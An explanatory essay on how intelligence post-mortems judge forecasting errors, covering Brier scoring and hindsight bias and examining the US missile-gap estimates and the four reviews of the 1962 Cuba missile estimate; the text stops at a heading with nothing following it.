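# What Intelligence Post-Mortems Show About Learning from Forecasting Errors

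## What is an intelligence post-mortem, and what would show that an institution had learned from one?

An intelligence post-mortem is a review, after the event, of how an intelligence service reached a judgement and why that judgement turned out right or wrong. Most follow a surprise. American officials, legislators and outside panels have held them over the Soviet missiles that appeared in Cuba in 1962, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraqi weapons that could not be found after the 2003 invasion. Israel's services have examined how they missed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The term was first used more narrowly, in the 1950s, when the office that drafted US estimates applied it to a list of the important things its staff had not known when writing an estimate. The office produced 78 such lists in 1957 and 1958, and they began to repeat one another because the gaps were widely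 known but hard to fill.

An agency can accept every criticism in a review and still forecast no better than before. Any test of whether it has improved has to start with what it was forecasting.

### Estimates and the people who write them

An estimate is a formal intelligence judgement about something unknown or still to come. Sherman Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, sorted the statements in an estimate into three kinds. Some state known facts, such as that the Soviet Union has a heavy jet bomber, the Bison. Others concern things that are knowable but unknown to the analyst. A Soviet official could have given the exact number of Bisons, but American analysts had to calculate it, even though they had photographed the aircraft and timed it in flight. The rest concern things that no one can know, such as how many bombers of a newer type the Soviets would have in five years. Soviet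 leaders might not have decided yet, or might later change their minds.

This distinction affects how a reviewer should judge an error. When analysts miscount existing bombers, the true number is on record somewhere, and better spying might have found it. Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates at the CIA for about 15 years, admitted that the CIA and the Air Force still disagreed about the Bison and that analysts had recently raised their count of another bomber by about 15%. When analysts misjudge a decision that a foreign leader has not yet made, there was no answer to find, so it is fairer to ask whether they gave sensible odds.

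The most formal American estimate is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgement of the US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, known together as the intelligence community. A Special NIE is written at short notice. The Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) led the community until 2005, and the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) has led it since. Ford (1993) writes in *Estimative Intelligence* that one purpose of an NIE is to create a formal record, so that later officers can judge how well the estimators served policymakers. Reviewers can use that record instead of relying on people's memories.

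An NIE usually begins with a request from the executive branch. A senior officer of the National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts under the DNI that manages NIEs, writes terms of reference that set the questions, the division of labour and the timetable. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, the agencies comment on these terms before drafting begins. One or more analysts then write a draft, and the National Intelligence Council criticises it. Agency representatives go through the text line by line and, according to the Belfer Center's *national intelligence estimates*, attach a level of confidence to each main judgement. The CIA's clandestine service checks the sources. Finally, the agency heads approve the paper, and it goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two intelligence committees of Congress.

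The time it takes to produce an estimate varies enormously. An official account reposted by the website OODA Loop describes an estimate that began with roundtables in October 2006 and was approved the following June. *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), by the Congressional Research Service, reports that the 2002 NIE on Iraq's weapons took four weeks. During the Suez crisis of 1956, one official drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour, and the agencies cleared it before midnight.

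Any agency may dissent from all or part of an estimate, according to a CIA description. The law requires the Council to include alternative views when it considers them appropriate, but the conclusions remain the DNI's official position. People who have run the process disagree about how coordination affects judgements. In *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Fingar (2011) argues that the aim is clarity rather than consensus, and that well-argued rival views now appear in the summary at the front, which did not always happen under the DCI. John McLaughlin, who managed estimates as deputy DCI, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation watered judgements down. Senior officials who reviewed the Iraq intelligence in 2004, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, complained that an NIE mostly compiles what the agencies already think, because its drafters are usually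 the analysts who wrote the earlier papers it draws on. If they are right, a reviewer who concentrates on the coordination meetings will often miss the mistake because it was made before them.

It is not clear who will do this work in future. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that Bill Pulte, then acting DNI, dismissed at least 21 of the Council's career staff. Earlier cuts under Tulsi Gabbard had removed about 500 people from the DNI's office, according to Gabbard's own figure, cited in Griffin's *Estimating the estimators*. By November 2026 a new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some former employees to come back, according to NBC News reporting in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

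### Who conducts the review

Seven review designs recur, and they differ in who conducts the review and for whom, how much the reviewers may see, and whether the public ever reads the result.

- Review by the office concerned: the people who made the estimate explain how they came to it.
- Standing review staff: a permanent office examines analysis routinely, scandal or no scandal.
- Advisory board: outsiders with security clearances investigate and report privately to the head of government.
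- Rival-team exercise: a second group receives the same evidence and reaches its own estimate.
- Public commission: a temporary panel, mostly of prominent outsiders, investigates and publishes.
- Legislative inquiry: elected overseers and their staff call for documents and question witnesses.
- Routine scoring: someone logs every forecast with its probability and later compares it with what happened.

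A rival team normally works before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight cannot bias its conclusions, but no one can yet tell which team is right. Routine scoring automatically covers correct forecasts as well as wrong ones, and a standing staff may choose to review both. The other designs mostly start from a failure.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance is well calibrated at that level if about twenty of them happen. Checking this requires numbers, or at least words with agreed meanings. In 1951, for example, the board that oversaw US estimates polled its members on what they had meant by "a serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. One member had meant odds of about 80 to 20 in favour and another 20 to 80, with the rest in between.

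The usual measure of accuracy for numerical forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.2² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event always scores 0.25.

Forecasters get the best score on average by reporting their honest probabilities. Suppose an event has a true chance *p* and the forecaster states *f*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The second term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so both exaggerating confidence and hedging make the score worse on average.

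A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative, though. Suppose half of a hundred possible events happen. A forecaster who gives each one a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which events are more likely, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another gives a 90% chance to fifty events, of which 45 happen, and a 10% chance to the other fifty, of which five happen. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better (lower) score of 0.09.

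### One surprise in ten

Suppose an office gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, and 10% is exactly right in every case. The chance that none of them happens is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 65%. The office will therefore probably face a surprise, and quite possibly an inquiry, even though it made no error. A review of that surprise alone cannot show that the office was wrong.

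A post-mortem that examines only a surprise can misjudge the forecasts that preceded it. Suppose an office gave each of ten independent events a 10% chance, a rival gave each a 30% chance, and exactly one occurred. Judged on that event alone, the rival looks three times better, because it gave three times the probability to what happened. But the full record favours the office by about three to one, since the probability of exactly one event occurring is about 39% if the true chances are 10%, and about 12% if they are 30%. A post-mortem misses this because no one investigates the nine events that did not occur.

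This defence has limits. An office that had put the chance of the event at 0.1% would have much more to explain after a single surprise than one that had said 10%. The defence also assumes that forecasts are independent, which is generous, since one mistaken belief about a foreign leader's caution may lead analysts to get a whole group of them wrong. And although a reviewer can't tell from a single case whether the odds were right, they can still discover that someone lost a document or ignored a source.

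### What knowing the answer does to a reviewer

Reviewers know how a case ended, and experiments suggest that they cannot simply set that knowledge aside. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave readers a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. Readers without an ending put the probability of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57%. False endings also raised the probabilities readers gave to those outcomes, so the effect cannot have come from readers spotting real clues to the actual result. In follow-up experiments Fischhoff told participants to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and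 their answers still leaned towards it.

This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. It also distorts memory. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, also in 1975, reported on students who had estimated the probabilities of possible events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. An interview with an analyst two years after a failure is therefore weak evidence of what the analyst thought at the time, and a dated draft is much better. Hindsight also affects how people read old reports. Kent accepted that a few of the thousand or more observer reports on Cuba pointed to missiles, but those few stand out only to someone who knows which ones to pick.

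Outcome bias is a different error, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed this in 1988 with cases such as a surgeon's choice to operate at a stated risk of death. Participants rated the choice more highly when the patient lived. Hindsight bias leads a reviewer to say that the analysts should have foreseen the event, while a reviewer with outcome bias may accept that 10% was a reasonable estimate and still rate the analysts lower because the event occurred.

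### The missing successes

Even a reviewer free of both biases will be misled by studying only failures. Suppose ten of a hundred estimates were wrong, and in eight of those ten the analysts relied heavily on a foreign government's past behaviour. A panel that reads only those ten will probably name this reliance as the cause. But if the analysts did the same in 72 of the ninety correct estimates, the reliance was equally common, at 80%, in right and wrong estimates. A rule against it might well do harm. Kent claimed that formal estimates had been right in hundreds of cases, often through just this kind of reasoning. He gave no count of right and wrong estimates, so his claim is hard to assess, but reviewers would be right to ask how often such reasoning succeeded.

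Attention to failures also changes what analysts write. Kent described the appeal of the worst-case estimate, which lists everything an adversary could do and warns of it all, leaving congressional investigators with "lean pickings". He thought readers would either stop listening or become frightened and make bad decisions. The Brier score penalizes this habit. If the office with ten 10% events had given each a 60% chance, and one had occurred, its score would have worsened from 0.09 to 0.34, even though a panel that looked only at the event that occurred would have praised its foresight.

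### Four levels of learning

The common claim that an agency "learned the lessons" of a failure can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

A finding is a conclusion about what went wrong. To support it, reviewers need documents from the time and some comparison with estimates that turned out to be right.

The text of a new rule is enough to show that an institution has told its analysts to work differently. The main American example is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards, the written rules for sound analysis, including a common vocabulary for probabilities. Curlee and Feinberg think that it helped modestly, mainly by making different agencies' papers easier to compare, and that its ideas differ little from those in a book Kent published in 1949. That improvement is in how papers read, and it doesn't show whether their judgements came true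 more often.

Changed practice means that analysts do the work differently. Training records and officials' assurances are weak evidence of this. A better test would be to take papers from before and after the rule, hide the dates, and have readers grade them against the standard. Such tests are laborious, and those in charge often rely on impressions instead. Fingar, who helped to design the DNI's approach to organising analysis after 2005, described his own judgements of how well it worked as "largely subjective and impressionistic".

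Better accuracy means that forecasts match events more closely than before. Accuracy can improve without any review, for instance when a new satellite lets analysts count what they used to guess, and it may not improve even when everyone follows the new rules. To show an improvement, an evaluator needs many scored forecasts from before and after the change, on questions of similar difficulty, and preferably a comparison group that did not change its methods. Suppose a reform lowers the average Brier score from 0.20 to 0.17, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator would need about 1,100 independent forecasts from each period. Kent put the number of NIEs at 50 to 80 a year. If each contained four scorable judgements, collecting enough forecasts would take between three and six years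 on either side of the reform.

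## What corrected the missile-gap estimates?

Between 1957 and 1961, US intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would soon have. These missiles could reach the United States from Soviet territory. Columnists called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap, and John Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, the agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM numbers for that year by roughly nine-tenths, mostly because of satellite photographs, although earlier reviews had helped analysts know where to look.

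Howard Stoertz wrote the CIA's own short history of the missile-gap episode in November 1968. The agency's deputy director for intelligence had requested it for the Director of Central Intelligence to use with the incoming Nixon administration. Stoertz's talking paper survives in the CIA's *Documentation for the Alleged "Missile Gap"* (1970). According to that file, he sent out four copies under restricted distribution, and when the agency's historians asked for one in 1970, the intelligence directorate had none to spare. Stoertz was reviewing his own office's work, since in 1956 he had joined the staff that drafted the estimates. He also wrote seven years after the estimates were corrected, so his review could not have contributed to the correction.

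### The estimates and the outcome

The estimates made before Sputnik were better than those that followed it. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff notes that from 1954 to March 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was close to the truth. The Soviets then tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In a special estimate that December, the agencies moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959 and judged that the Soviets could have 500 missiles sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

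Stoertz recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that analysts had picked arbitrary numbers, such as 100 and 500, and estimated the earliest dates by which the Soviets might reach them, so the 500 was not quite a prediction. In February 1960 the agencies began to give a probable number of launchers instead. The switch to launchers matters because a missile in storage adds little to a first attack. It also means that part of the fall from 500 came from a change in what analysts were counting.

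The table below gives each estimate's projected number of operational launchers for mid-1961, except that the September figures are for the time of writing or shortly before. The figures come from an essay by two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*; the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961); and the September estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

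| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Low end of the range |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 | No separate figure |

The February 1960 estimate of 140 to 200 launchers was about 6 to 20 times the September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25. Parkinson and Potter, using later analysis of the whole Soviet programme, put the true number in mid-1961 at four, and Garthoff gives the same figure. The February 1960 estimate was 35 to 50 times that number, and the corrected estimate was still 2.5 to 6 times too high.

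### From test flights to hundreds of launchers

The agencies knew a good deal about Soviet testing. They tracked flights from the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan using radar and intercepted signals, and U-2 spy planes had photographed the launch pads there. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, whose office drafted the estimates, dictated a briefing note that Stoertz later found and attached to his review. Kent thought the analysts could be fairly confident about the missile's range, design and performance. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal", and wrote that his office would have preferred to give no numbers. It gave them because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer. Stoertz adds that American defence planners were pressing for figures.

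Analysts inferred the number of missiles from what Soviet industry could produce. In an annex to the CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, they judged that one large factory could build 10 to 15 ICBMs a month after an 18-month build-up. If it had started in early 1959 and run without major interruptions, it would have built 200 to 300 by mid-1961. But the analysts had not found the factory. They had narrowed the search to a few large plants, probably in the city of Kuybyshev.

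The analysts also had to make assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted, and an earlier mistake had taught them little about this. In the mid-1950s the agencies had forecast about 500 Soviet long-range bombers that never appeared. Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, argues that Air Force analysts kept the number and changed the weapon from bombers to missiles. Stoertz gives a milder account, in which analysts concluded that the Soviets had shifted their effort from bombers to missiles. In both accounts, the failed forecast did not lead analysts to question the assumption behind it, that Moscow was determined to threaten the United States with a large force as soon as it could.

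But nobody had found any launch sites beyond the test range. The estimators decided that the Soviets might have deployed missiles even though there was no firm evidence of it. Whether this was reasonable depends on how much of the likely territory they had been able to search. Suppose the Soviets had built 140 launchers in complexes of eight, the size assumed in the September 1961 estimate, and had scattered these roughly 18 complexes independently across the likely regions. If American cameras had covered a tenth of those regions, the chance of missing every complex would have been 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. With half the regions covered, it would have been about 1 in 260,000.

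But the calculation holds only if an analyst would recognise a launch site in a photograph. In 1960 no one knew what an operational Soviet site looked like, and some Air Force officers believed it could look like anything. Kaplan recounts briefings at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, that described barns and medieval monasteries as missile sites. For anyone who believed this, no number of photographs without a recognisable launch site could have been evidence against a large Soviet missile force.

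### Who came closer

The Army and Navy took the missing sites more seriously, and their estimates were much closer to the truth. The Air Force's estimates stayed too high even after the correction. In June 1961 it was still forecasting that the Soviets would have 1,450 ICBMs in mid-1966, a total they did not reach until 1971, according to Garthoff.

Each service's estimate supported its own budget. A large Soviet force was an argument for more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force operated, and a small one left more money for the Army and Navy. Stoertz knew several of the officers involved and told WGBH that he thought most of them sincere, though he felt that the Air Force had held on to its first estimate too long. Outsiders can't easily tell sincere judgment from self-interest. It is unclear how much credit the low estimates deserve as analysis, since someone who always guesses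 low will be right when the true number is low. Kaplan reports that other agencies discounted the Navy's view partly because its intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

British intelligence is a better comparison because its analysts had no stake in the American budget and worked from very similar, perhaps identical, raw material. Their estimates of the Soviet ICBM programme were more accurate, largely because they started from different assumptions. The thin evidence was therefore compatible with estimates other than the American ones. But the same British analysts did relatively poorly for most of the period on medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain, so it is difficult to credit them with a generally better method.

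Outside experts did not correct the American estimates either. In 1958 and 1959 the CIA consulted 40 advisers on missiles from industry, universities and elsewhere in government, as well as a panel of missile specialists under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. These experts could judge whether a rocket would work, but they had no better idea than the CIA of how many the Soviet leadership had ordered. Hardly any country had yet deployed an ICBM, so they had few precedents to generalise from.

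### What the reviews achieved before the satellites

Reviewers brought the estimates down a little, partly because of a critic who thought the CIA was too complacent. In August 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, that his staff were hiding Soviet tests from him. An interagency committee confirmed the CIA's count of six ICBM tests. According to Kaplan, Lanphier then pointed out that so few tests could not support a forecast of 100 missiles by 1959 or 1960, since his own company expected to need at least 20 tests before a missile was ready. Over the following months Dulles and his staff reluctantly came to agree that the estimate was wrong.

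The Hyland panel similarly concluded in August 1959 that the Soviet programme was deliberate and not a crash effort. It had expected 20 to 30 further tests since its last meeting, but the Soviets had carried out 15. The agencies adopted the panel's conclusion in their next estimates. But the panel did not doubt that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, and it still allowed for 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962.

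A more thorough review began in February 1960, after senators had given Dulles a hostile hearing. He ordered the agencies to pool their evidence on deployment, including a list of suspected launch sites that the Air Force had kept largely to itself. An interagency group assessed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the test range, rated four others as possible, and rated none as probable. Meanwhile, CIA analysts calculated from American experience that building a force as large as the one then forecast would take up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should have been hard to hide.

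These findings barely changed the estimate. That August the CIA's figure for mid-1961 was 150 launchers, well within the range it had given in February. Dissenting agencies attached 36 footnotes to the document. A CIA task force of about 30 analysts had been working on the problem since April, and in October its chief, Edward Proctor, reported no breakthrough and none in prospect. The Soviets had shot down a U-2 on 1 May, which ended the flights, so analysts had no new photographs to test their views against.

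A member of the group that examined the suspected sites gives a more favourable account in the National Security Agency article *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*. He recalls that the group's work contributed to the intelligence community's judgement that there was no missile gap, which could have reached Kennedy around the time of his inauguration. But he was writing some twenty years later, and the June 1961 estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet launchers does not support his account.

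One review from this period did make President Eisenhower more sceptical of the estimates. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the missing Soviet bombers. Goodpaster found that the old estimates had relied on doubtful production rates and on a second bomber factory that the Soviets never built. According to Kaplan, this gave Eisenhower the confidence to resist the new alarm about missiles. He was right to be sceptical, but the people writing the estimates went on making much the same kind of assumption.

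### New sources in 1961

Censors deleted the explanation of what produced the correction from the released copy of Stoertz's paper, but other records provide it. In August 1960 an American satellite in the CORONA programme returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. A flight in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's missile force was mostly bluff. Test launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a smaller successor to the cumbersome SS-6, and so had a reason to build few SS-6s.

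Photographs from June and July then showed two ICBM complexes that closely resembled installations at the test range. Analysts now knew what to look for, so a photograph without such a site became evidence that none was there. By September they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where deployment was most likely. The opening sentence of the estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, attributes the "sharp downward revision" to new information.

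The Hyland panel's record also suggests that new evidence corrected the estimates. The panel met again in early September 1961 with mostly new members and much the same task as in 1959, but the evidence had changed more than either. This time it found no more than 25 operational launch pads.

The earlier reviews still had some value. Analysts had already suspected three of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes in the September estimate, so the lists compiled in 1960 probably sped up the search. They had not suspected the other two, which suggests that the satellites would eventually have corrected the estimate without any list.

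Forecasts of future launchers improved along with the count of existing sites. In February 1960 the agencies forecast 350 to 450 launchers for mid-1963. In September 1961 they forecast 75 to 125, and the actual number was 91. The second forecast was easier to make, because it covered less than two years and analysts could already see some of the launchers under construction. Its drafters declined to give a figure for any later date because they had not yet reviewed the longer-term outlook using the new evidence. That was wise, as the agencies went on to underestimate the build-up of the later 1960s, and critics later cited that error to argue for the Team B exercise.

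### Did the estimates cause the crisis?

Stoertz maintained that the estimates "contributed" to the missile-gap crisis but "did not cause it". He blamed the shock of Soviet successes in 1957 and the public habit of comparing estimated Soviet forces with planned American ones. He pointed out that intelligence officers neither made such comparisons nor published their figures.

When Dulles presented lower figures to the Senate in January 1960, his critics accused the administration of changing its yardstick. Stoertz remembered Senator Stuart Symington saying that officials had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget. Symington and his allies mostly heard the Air Force's numbers, so a lower CIA figure might not have persuaded them.

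A missile gap is a difference between two numbers, and the Soviet number came from the intelligence estimates. Licklider (1970), in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, writes that the dispute arose "as a result of intelligence estimates" that the Soviets might have more ICBMs than the United States between 1960 and 1964. In 1959 the Secretary of Defense testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. He could hardly have said so if the agencies had been forecasting a few dozen launchers. Kennedy told voters that the country faced "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival" (quoted in Reeves, *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*). He would have struggled to make that claim without the estimates, though Sputnik would still have frightened Americans and he would no doubt still have attacked Eisenhower's defence policy. Stoertz was right that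 the estimates were not the only cause, but "contributed" understates his own office's part in the dispute.

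## Why did four reviews of the Cuba estimate reach different conclusions?

On 19 September 1962 the US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba. On 14 October a U-2 spy plane photographed missiles there. Between November 1962 and February 1963, officials and advisers carried out four secret reviews to explain two failures, the mistaken estimate and the late discovery of the missiles. The reviews differed most about the late discovery, because a full account of it would have embarrassed the White House as well as the CIA.

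### The estimate of 19 September

Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, concluded that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons and was arming it to deter an American invasion. The agencies knew that about 70 ships had brought Soviet weapons and construction equipment since mid-July, and that the Soviets were installing anti-aircraft missiles. They accepted that the Soviets could gain "considerable military advantage" from medium- and intermediate-range missiles on the island. But they thought a submarine base was more likely, and judged that either would be inconsistent with Soviet practice and policy.

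Kent, whose office drafted the estimate, later explained its reasoning. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier Cold War crises. Putting missiles in Cuba would be very risky for them, because Americans were so angry about Castro that the United States might attack. The estimators assumed that Soviet leaders knew this, and so expected them not to put missiles there.

Some of the evidence behind the estimate was weak. Amy Zegart, in an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), notes that the estimators relied on the belief that the Soviets had never put medium-range missiles even in their Eastern European satellites. Yet a State Department memo of January 1961 reported that a working group had concluded that as many as 200 of them might have moved into East Germany. The estimators also expected a missile base to need conspicuously more Soviet personnel than the 4,000 they believed were in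 Cuba. Soviet records later showed there were 41,900.

The estimators had also been slow to apply the lesson of the missile gap. Until early September 1962, they maintained that missiles in Cuba would add little to Soviet strength because ICBMs in the Soviet Union already covered the same targets. But a year earlier they had cut their count of those ICBMs to between 10 and 25, and a country with so few had much more to gain from placing shorter-range missiles near Florida. In *Consultants Report on the Estimative Process*, attached to Kirkpatrick (1963), three outside consultants found the delay surprising. The September estimate acknowledged the advantage, but its drafters did not say that they had changed their minds, and one of the consultants missed the change even when reading the estimates in order.

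### The photo gap

The agencies could have found the missiles without expecting them if they had kept photographing the whole island. In the spring of 1962, U-2s normally flew the length of Cuba twice a month. Max Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, describes how these flights stopped. On 10 September McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, called a meeting at which Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to the CIA's next flight. One U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August and another had just gone down over China. Rusk feared an international uproar if Cuba's new anti-aircraft missiles hit a U-2.

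Rusk proposed four shorter flights instead. Two stayed offshore and two crossed small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA normally cancelled a flight if it expected more than 25% cloud cover, so completing all four took until 7 October. When a U-2 photographed the missile site near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, it was the first American aircraft to photograph the area in 45 days.

These limits help to explain why the mistaken estimate stood for almost four weeks, but they did not cause it. Recognisable missile equipment reached the San Cristóbal area only on 17 or 18 September, a day or two before the agencies approved their text. The estimate also made the limits harder to lift. When Marshall Carter, who was running the CIA in its director's absence, asked on 20 September for the limits to be reconsidered, the agencies had just declared missiles unlikely, and Rusk easily put him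 off.

Rusk's caution had some basis. On 9 October a CIA officer put the odds of losing a U-2 over Cuba at 1 in 6. At those odds, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in two flights would be about 31%. The CIA was also partly responsible for the gap. According to the CIA Inspector General's report, *Handling of Intelligence Information During the Cuban Arms Build-up* (1962), the single flight the agency proposed on 10 September would also have missed the western end of the island. The limits still caused delays, because Kennedy insisted that the CIA finish its approved flights before asking for more.

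Historians disagree about how much the delay mattered. Raymond Garthoff, whom Holland quotes, argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's position. Holland worries more about a later discovery. By 20 October the CIA thought the most advanced site might be fully operational, so a further delay of a week or so could have left Kennedy facing missiles ready to fire.

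### Four reviews

The table compares the reviews. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, received the first two and supervised the third.

| Review | Author and reader | Date | The agencies' analysis | The missing flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman report | Richard Lehman, a senior CIA officer, for McCone | November 1962 | Analysts distrusted missile reports after 282 false ones before July | The CIA stopped proposing flights that it expected officials to refuse |
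| Inspector General's report | The CIA's internal investigator, for McCone | 12 November 1962, revised 20 November | Estimators were not prepared to believe that the Soviets would take the risk | Rusk's objection turned one flight into four, which took nearly a month |
| US Intelligence Board report | A committee from the CIA, State Department, Defense Intelligence Agency and National Security Agency, chaired by McCone, for the President's advisory board | 26 December 1962, final on 3 January 1963 | Good on the whole | Bad weather and the split into four flights caused delay; the records did not settle whether there was a ban on flying over anti-aircraft sites |
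| President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board report | Outside advisers chaired by James Killian, for Kennedy | 4 February 1963 | Estimators had poor coverage, held too rigidly to their view of Soviet caution and read the clues without imagination | The agencies asked for too few flights |

Holland argues in *The Politics of Postmortems* that the main conclusions depended on who wrote each review, when, and for whom. A wrong estimate reflected badly only on the intelligence agencies, unless the White House had interfered with it. The missing flights reflected badly on the officials who had restricted them.

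The documents largely support Holland's account of the flights. Lehman and the Inspector General both recorded the limits on flights, and both worked for McCone, who was angry about the limits. The third report came from a committee that included the State Department, whose head had proposed the four shorter flights. Carter's *Memo to the Director of Intelligence and Research* (1963) shows that the agencies on the US Intelligence Board then approved the report as final. According to Smith's *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), the report's favourable tone infuriated Killian's board, and one member called McCone's praise for the CIA a "snow job".

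Killian's board reported to the president whose officials had limited the flights. In its report, reprinted in the CIA's *The Aftermath*, the board stressed that Kennedy had authorised every U-2 flight his advisers recommended. Bundy circulated almost the same claim to senior officials that month. The claim was true but misleading, because the CIA had stopped proposing flights over the areas in question after officials made clear they would not approve them. Minutes of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board show that Killian had been in touch with Bundy about the review, but they record Bundy encouraging the board to take its time and produce a solid report.

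The reviewers also disagreed about Kennedy's early September order to keep intelligence on offensive weapons in Cuba out of almost all intelligence publications. The Inspector General thought the order had prolonged analysts' scepticism "until the eleventh hour". Killian's board called it wise and necessary, and blamed the agencies for misinterpreting it.

But the board also criticised the officials who approved flights for not looking again at low-level flights, which the Secretary of Defense had put off. It described Rusk's objection, and thought the officials should have had a chance to reconsider once the delays became clear. Holland therefore goes too far in writing that the board blamed the near-disaster solely on the CIA. McCone returned the Inspector General's first version with 27 numbered questions and comments. He wrote beside one passage that it sounded like an excuse, and he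 doubted that the publishing ban had done serious harm. The Inspector General added evidence and kept the finding rather than simply writing what McCone wanted.

The reviews disagreed partly because they differed in scope. The Inspector General had to trace how raw reports moved through the CIA, and picked out eight that pointed to offensive missiles. Killian's board looked for any clue to Soviet intentions since May, including the arrival of Soviet rocket specialists, and listed 35 examples. The two numbers therefore measure different things. Author, reader, date and scope all changed from one review to the next, so it is impossible to tell from four cases how much each factor contributed. The safest conclusion is that a reviewer's loyalties had the most effect where the facts implicated the review's reader. This problem returned when the mandates for reviews of the Iraq intelligence left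 out policymakers' conduct.

### Kent's defence

Kent replied to the critics in 1964 in a classified CIA journal. He admitted the estimate was wrong but denied that any method could have reliably produced the right answer from the same evidence. He thought two or three at most of the Inspector General's eight reports should have made analysts stop and think, and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong. He expected analysts to make the same mistake again in a similar case with similar evidence.

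Kent considered the alternatives worse. A mere list of possibilities would not help a planner, and a worst-case estimate, which he distrusted in general, would have gone beyond the evidence. He also rejected the complaint that his staff had failed to see the world through Soviet eyes, saying they tried to do so every day. He recalled that one service had set up a mock Kremlin, staffed partly by former Communists, which produced perfect Marxist solutions that no actual Soviet leader would have considered.

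He also did not regret leaving the estimate unrevised in early October. He thought the new reports would have justified softening it but would not have prompted the government to act urgently. Policymakers were already receiving those reports through daily intelligence.

Sherman Kent argued mainly that the Soviets had made the mistake. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", he wrote, and he took the American reaction as proof that his office had correctly judged the risk to the Soviets. He conceded only that analysts should learn more about how information reached Soviet leaders. The Soviet ambassador, he suggested, might have reported the American mood accurately, but Moscow might have preferred stolen documents.

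Kent was right that his office lacked direct evidence, but weak evidence is also a reason to be less confident that nothing is happening. The 1963 consultants suggested phrases such as "at least a twenty per cent chance" for unlikely but dangerous events, because too many readers took "probably not" to mean "never". Such a phrase would have fitted what Kent's office knew and given Carter a better argument for more flights.

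Khrushchev's decision also may not have been as foolish as Kent believed. According to Smith, Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. He nearly succeeded in making them operational. Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, so Kent may have misjudged even the American position, as Coffey points out in *The Cuban Missile Crisis Redux*.

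### Two replies to Kent

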